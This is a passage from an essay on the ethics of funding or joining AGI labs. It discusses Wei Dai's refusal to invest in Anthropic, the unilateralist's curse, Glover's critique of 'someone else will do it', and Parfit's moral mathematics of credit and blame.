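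Dai replied that the theory was not why he had refused. He didn't want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans and views on safety, or to take part in something he thought increased the risk of catastrophe. He also worried that owning a stake would bias him in Anthropic's favour. He said he was too confused about how to apply functional decision theory to rely on it, and mostly used standard game theory and common-sense ethics instead. Someone later asked whether he regretted the decision, since the stake would have grown about 350-fold and he could have done a lot of good with the money. He said he didn't, partly because he finds it hard to identify people he can fund without worrying that they will do more harm than good.

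Tallinn explained that he used the theory's name loosely, to mean thinking about policies and how they would apply to people like himself. He thought he and Dai were similar enough for this to make sense. Dai doubted it, suspecting that the people whose decisions really depend on the same reasoning as one's own are "basically just copies of oneself in other possible universes". He gave the reason that human decisions also depend on attitudes to risk, ethical beliefs and opinions of other people's intentions.

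I think Dai is closer to the truth about investors. The argument for refusing works only to the extent that investors' decisions are correlated, and a single exception can be enough to defeat it. If one of the ten investors would invest no matter what the others thought, the other nine achieve nothing by refusing. If Tallinn is right that venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic anyway, then Anthropic had plenty of potential investors who would never have asked what people like them should do.

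Tallinn also pointed out that his policy of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on safety resembles those of Dustin Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute. But this correlation isn't enough to show that they would act differently if he did. Two people may both carry umbrellas because it is raining, but if one leaves his at home, the other will still take hers. Investors who know each other can also change each other's minds, as Tallinn might have done by publicly refusing to invest in Anthropic. Causal decision theory already counts that influence as an ordinary effect of his choice.

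Two parties can sometimes agree to hold back without thinking alike. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* considers two sides that could each build a superintelligent AI. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by building, whether or not the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. Suppose that winning is worth 1 to a side, losing is worth −1, a catastrophe is worth −9, and the outcome where neither builds is worth 0. With a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, a side that builds alone can expect −1, so it would rather hold back if the other does. If the other side builds anyway, holding back is worth −2.6 and racing is worth −1.8, so it races.

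Both sides will therefore hold back if each is sure that the other will. Below a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, each is tempted to build while the other holds back, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. This assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. If the loser's can too, as under cumulative risk, a high enough danger gives each side reason to hold back even if the other builds. Two funders who each plan to back a lab because they expect the other to do so may likewise need only a reliable promise to hold back, which is much easier to arrange than identical reasoning.

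### The most confident go first

Funders who reason independently can still fund too many projects, because those who make the largest mistakes are the most likely to act. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, described this as a problem for any group whose members can each act alone. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same, but one person who thought a few rabbits would do little harm was enough.

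The problem is called the unilateralist's curse, after the "winner's curse" in auctions. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. The unilateralist's curse works the same way, except that everyone involved is trying to do what is best for the world.

In the model of Bostrom and colleagues, an initiative has a true value V, and each of N people estimates it with an independent random error. They act if their estimate is above zero. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that at least one person acts is

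P = 1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1, so nobody should act. One person alone would wrongly go ahead 16 per cent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one does is about 50 per cent, and with ten it is 82 per cent, even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards optimism.

The model fits several funders who are considering the same careful team. Nine of ten may decide that the team would do more harm than good, but it can still go ahead if the tenth funds it. The model fits founders less well, because each founder judges a different project, while in the model the value of acting is the same whoever acts. But founders who overestimate how careful they would be are still more likely to start a project.

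Suppose fifty teams are considering starting an AGI project. Ten are careful, with a 10 per cent risk, and forty are careless, with a 30 per cent risk. Each has an 80 per cent chance of judging correctly which kind it is, and starts only if it thinks it is careful. On average, eight careful teams and eight careless ones start. All sixteen believe their risk is 10 per cent, but their average risk is 20 per cent. A funder who accepts a founder's estimate will think a 26 per cent chance of displacement is enough to break even, but the chance needs to be 58 per cent. Real founders probably judge themselves less accurately, since they have strong reasons to want to believe they are careful.

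Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The simplest is for every funder who could act to share what they know before deciding. But this takes time, the funders may not know who the others are, and they may still disagree afterward. Sharing can also be dangerous, because founders who explained their designs in enough detail for others to judge the risk might be teaching their competitors how to build AGI.

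People who can't talk to each other can still allow for the curse. A sensible bidder in an auction asks what the item is probably worth if nobody else was willing to pay as much, and bids less. A funder can likewise ask whether a team would still look good if every other funder had turned it down. In one of the paper's calculations, the true values vary around zero as much as the errors in people's estimates do. If two people can act, each should do so only if their estimate is above 0.54, and if four can, only if it is above 1. But a funder rarely knows how many others have considered a team or how large their errors are. Bostrom and colleagues admit that most people can't do this reasoning well.

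Their remaining proposal is to let the group decide, even if some members still disagree. They point out that letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards action, but the tallest person might have poor judgement, so a majority vote would be better. Biology has a precedent for deciding as a group. In 1974, American researchers agreed to stop certain experiments on recombinant DNA until they had discussed the dangers. The pause lasted until February 1975, when participants at a conference agreed on guidelines. When a vote isn't possible, people can try to imagine how one would go and act on the result.

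The result of a vote depends on who can take part. Bostrom and colleagues note that people who thought an initiative was a bad idea may never have acquired the means to carry it out, so a vote among those who could act would exclude them. This is a serious problem for AGI, because a meeting of people ready to start a lab would give no vote to Dai, MIRI's leaders, or the billions of other people whom a catastrophe would kill. Participants might also ignore the result.

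The curse works in reverse when an agreement needs everyone's consent. If all the leading developers must accept a pause, the one that most underestimates its value can block it.

The main objection is that people who ignored the majority have done a lot of good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues admit it is unclear whether their principle would have made history go better. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, and most people with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that societies used to discourage independent action so strongly that the curse may have corrected excessive caution.

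Such an excess is hard to see in AGI development today, when investors are so eager to fund new labs. But conformity would have a drawback here too, because a group that wrongly distrusted a careful team could prevent it from displacing a riskier one.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

People also use replaceability as a moral excuse. An engineer at a careless lab may say that someone else would take the job, and an investor may say that the lab would find the money elsewhere. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 paper, which appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003). His example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist thinks it would be better if nobody did the work, but says, correctly, that somebody else will do it if he refuses. Glover observes that a hired killer or a torturer could often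 say the same.

Even so, he doesn't reject the excuse outright. He thinks acts are right or wrong because of their consequences. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), notes for an ethics course, his view is that an act that would really make no difference isn't wrong. But he thinks people are often mistaken when they say their act makes no difference.

Funders sometimes mistake a small difference for no difference. Glover imagines a hundred armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a plate of a hundred beans. The next week the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes one bean from every plate instead. No single bandit now noticeably harms any villager, but the villagers still lose their lunches. Glover concludes that when many small acts add up to a harm, each person who contributes is responsible for a fraction of it.

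That principle applies to an investor who supplies a hundredth of the money that makes a careless lab bigger and faster. It applies less easily when the lab needs a fixed sum and has already raised it. Glover compares this to an election in which one more vote for the winner changes nothing.

Another common reply is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same, but Glover thinks this doesn't help. He cites the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that a full description of the scientist's act must include that someone equally qualified would take the job if he refused. If everyone in that position took the job, the result would be the same as if he alone did. Leaving out such facts can lead to disaster, as when a country disarms because it would be good if every country did, and its enemies then destroy it. Functional decision theory partly avoids this problem because it considers only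 the people whose decisions are actually linked.

Glover thinks the side effects of taking the job are more important. If the scientist refuses, he can look for more useful work, which the person who replaces him might never have done. Colleagues who respect him may think better of weapons research if he joins it. Refusing on principle can make the research less respectable, whereas a rival who lost the job to him would probably only complain about the lack of jobs. He would also find it harder to campaign against the research while being paid to do it. If he took the job planning to work as slowly as he could, he would have to lie every day, and the habit might spread to the rest of his life.

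Most of this applies to someone who funds or joins an AGI lab. Dai wanted to avoid endorsing Anthropic and to stay unbiased, and both reasons would hold even if another investor took his place. But side effects don't always favour refusing. Glover imagines a scientist with a large family, no influence and almost no chance of other work, who might do less harm by accepting the job. An investor has a better excuse than that scientist if he would use his stake to make a lab more careful and his replacement would not.

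Glover also describes "spirals", in which an act influences other people, whose acts then influence more people. For example, when people begin to sell a currency, others lose confidence and sell too. If each new AGI lab persuades investors that another would be profitable, the first few grants may matter much more than they seem to. Nobody can predict when a spiral will begin, but Glover thinks anyone who cares about consequences has to consider the possibility.

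Some people would refuse to work on AGI even if they were certain that refusing would make no difference, because they don't want to be the ones who cause a catastrophe. Glover finds a similar thought in the Nobel lecture of Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who says that lies may come into the world, and even rule it, but not through him. Glover admires people who live by this principle, but thinks it can lead them to put avoiding guilt ahead of other people's lives. If joining a lab would lower the risk, someone who refuses to join makes everyone else a little less safe.

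### Sharing out the credit and the blame

Derek Parfit returned to these problems in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. The first mistake is to think that each member of a group produces an equal share of what the group achieves. In his example, four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners. If a fifth joins them, each one's equal share is twenty lives. But the other four would have saved all the miners anyway, and the fifth could have saved ten other people, who now die.

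Counting shares can also mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose that the rescue needs all four people, and one of them could instead save fifty others elsewhere. His equal share of the hundred is only twenty-five, so counting shares favors leaving, but if he leaves, the hundred die. Parfit concludes that people should ignore their share and compare what will happen if they act with what will happen if they don't.

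Credit counted this way can add up to more than the total good. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* gives the example of a debater who wins by two votes to one. She and the two judges who voted for her are each responsible for the whole victory, because any of them could have prevented it. Likewise, if a careful team needs $3 million from each of two funders, each funder can claim the full 12.8-point reduction in risk, but they shouldn't add their claims.

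The method gives each funder the right answer if the other's decision is fixed, but two funders who both follow it can make the wrong choice together. Suppose either funder could instead spend $3 million on safety research that lowers the risk by 8 points. If one funder is going to back the team, the other should back it too, since 12.8 points is more than 8. But if both chose research, they would lower the risk by about 16 points. Parfit says that in cases like this, each person may have acted rightly given what the other did, although they acted wrongly together.

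Of Parfit's cases, the closest to a late funder's situation is one in which many people pour water into a cart for thirsty, wounded men. Someone who arrives with another pint when the cart is full has no reason to pour it in, but those who came earlier did nothing wrong if they couldn't have known there would be too much. Similarly, four funders who paid at the same moment, without being able to know about each other, may each have made a reasonable decision. A fifth who knows about the other four doesn't have that excuse. The fifth grant would also do harm, whereas the extra pint would only be wasted.

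Blame is harder to assign, because people can do serious harm together even if none of them makes a difference alone. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, each can say the man would have died anyway. Parfit thinks both acted wrongly because they belong to a group that killed him. On his view, the group responsible is the smallest one whose members could have prevented the death by all acting differently.

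Parfit contrasts two cases in which one person has given a man a fatal and painful poison and a second person kills him painlessly before it works. In one, the second person would have killed the man anyway, and shares the blame. In the other, the second person acts only because the man is about to die and because killing him is the only way to save someone else. Parfit says that this person does nothing wrong. An investor might similarly say that a dangerous lab would have found the money elsewhere. If he would have invested even if the lab couldn't have, then on Parfit's view replaceability does not excuse him. If he invested only because the lab was certain to go ahead, and he uses his stake to make it safer, replaceability may excuse him. But he can't then take credit for any rival the lab displaces, since that would have happened without him.

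Eggleston (2003), in *Does Participation Matter?*, argues that Parfit contradicts himself about whether taking part matters when it makes no difference. The principle that condemns both gunmen seems to give the fifth rescuer a reason to stand on the platform, although Parfit says he should go and save the other ten people.

American courts have tended to blame everyone involved. Eggleston cites a legal rule that when two causes combine to produce an indivisible harm, such as a death, each is responsible for all of it, even if either would have been enough. In a 1948 case, two hunters fired at a quail and hit a companion. Perhaps only one had hit him, but the court held each hunter liable unless he could prove that he hadn't. It did so partly because the injured man might otherwise go uncompensated, unable to show whose shot it was. A similar rule for AGI labs would stop investors from escaping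 responsibility by blaming each other, but a new funder still wouldn't know whether one more lab would raise or lower the risk.
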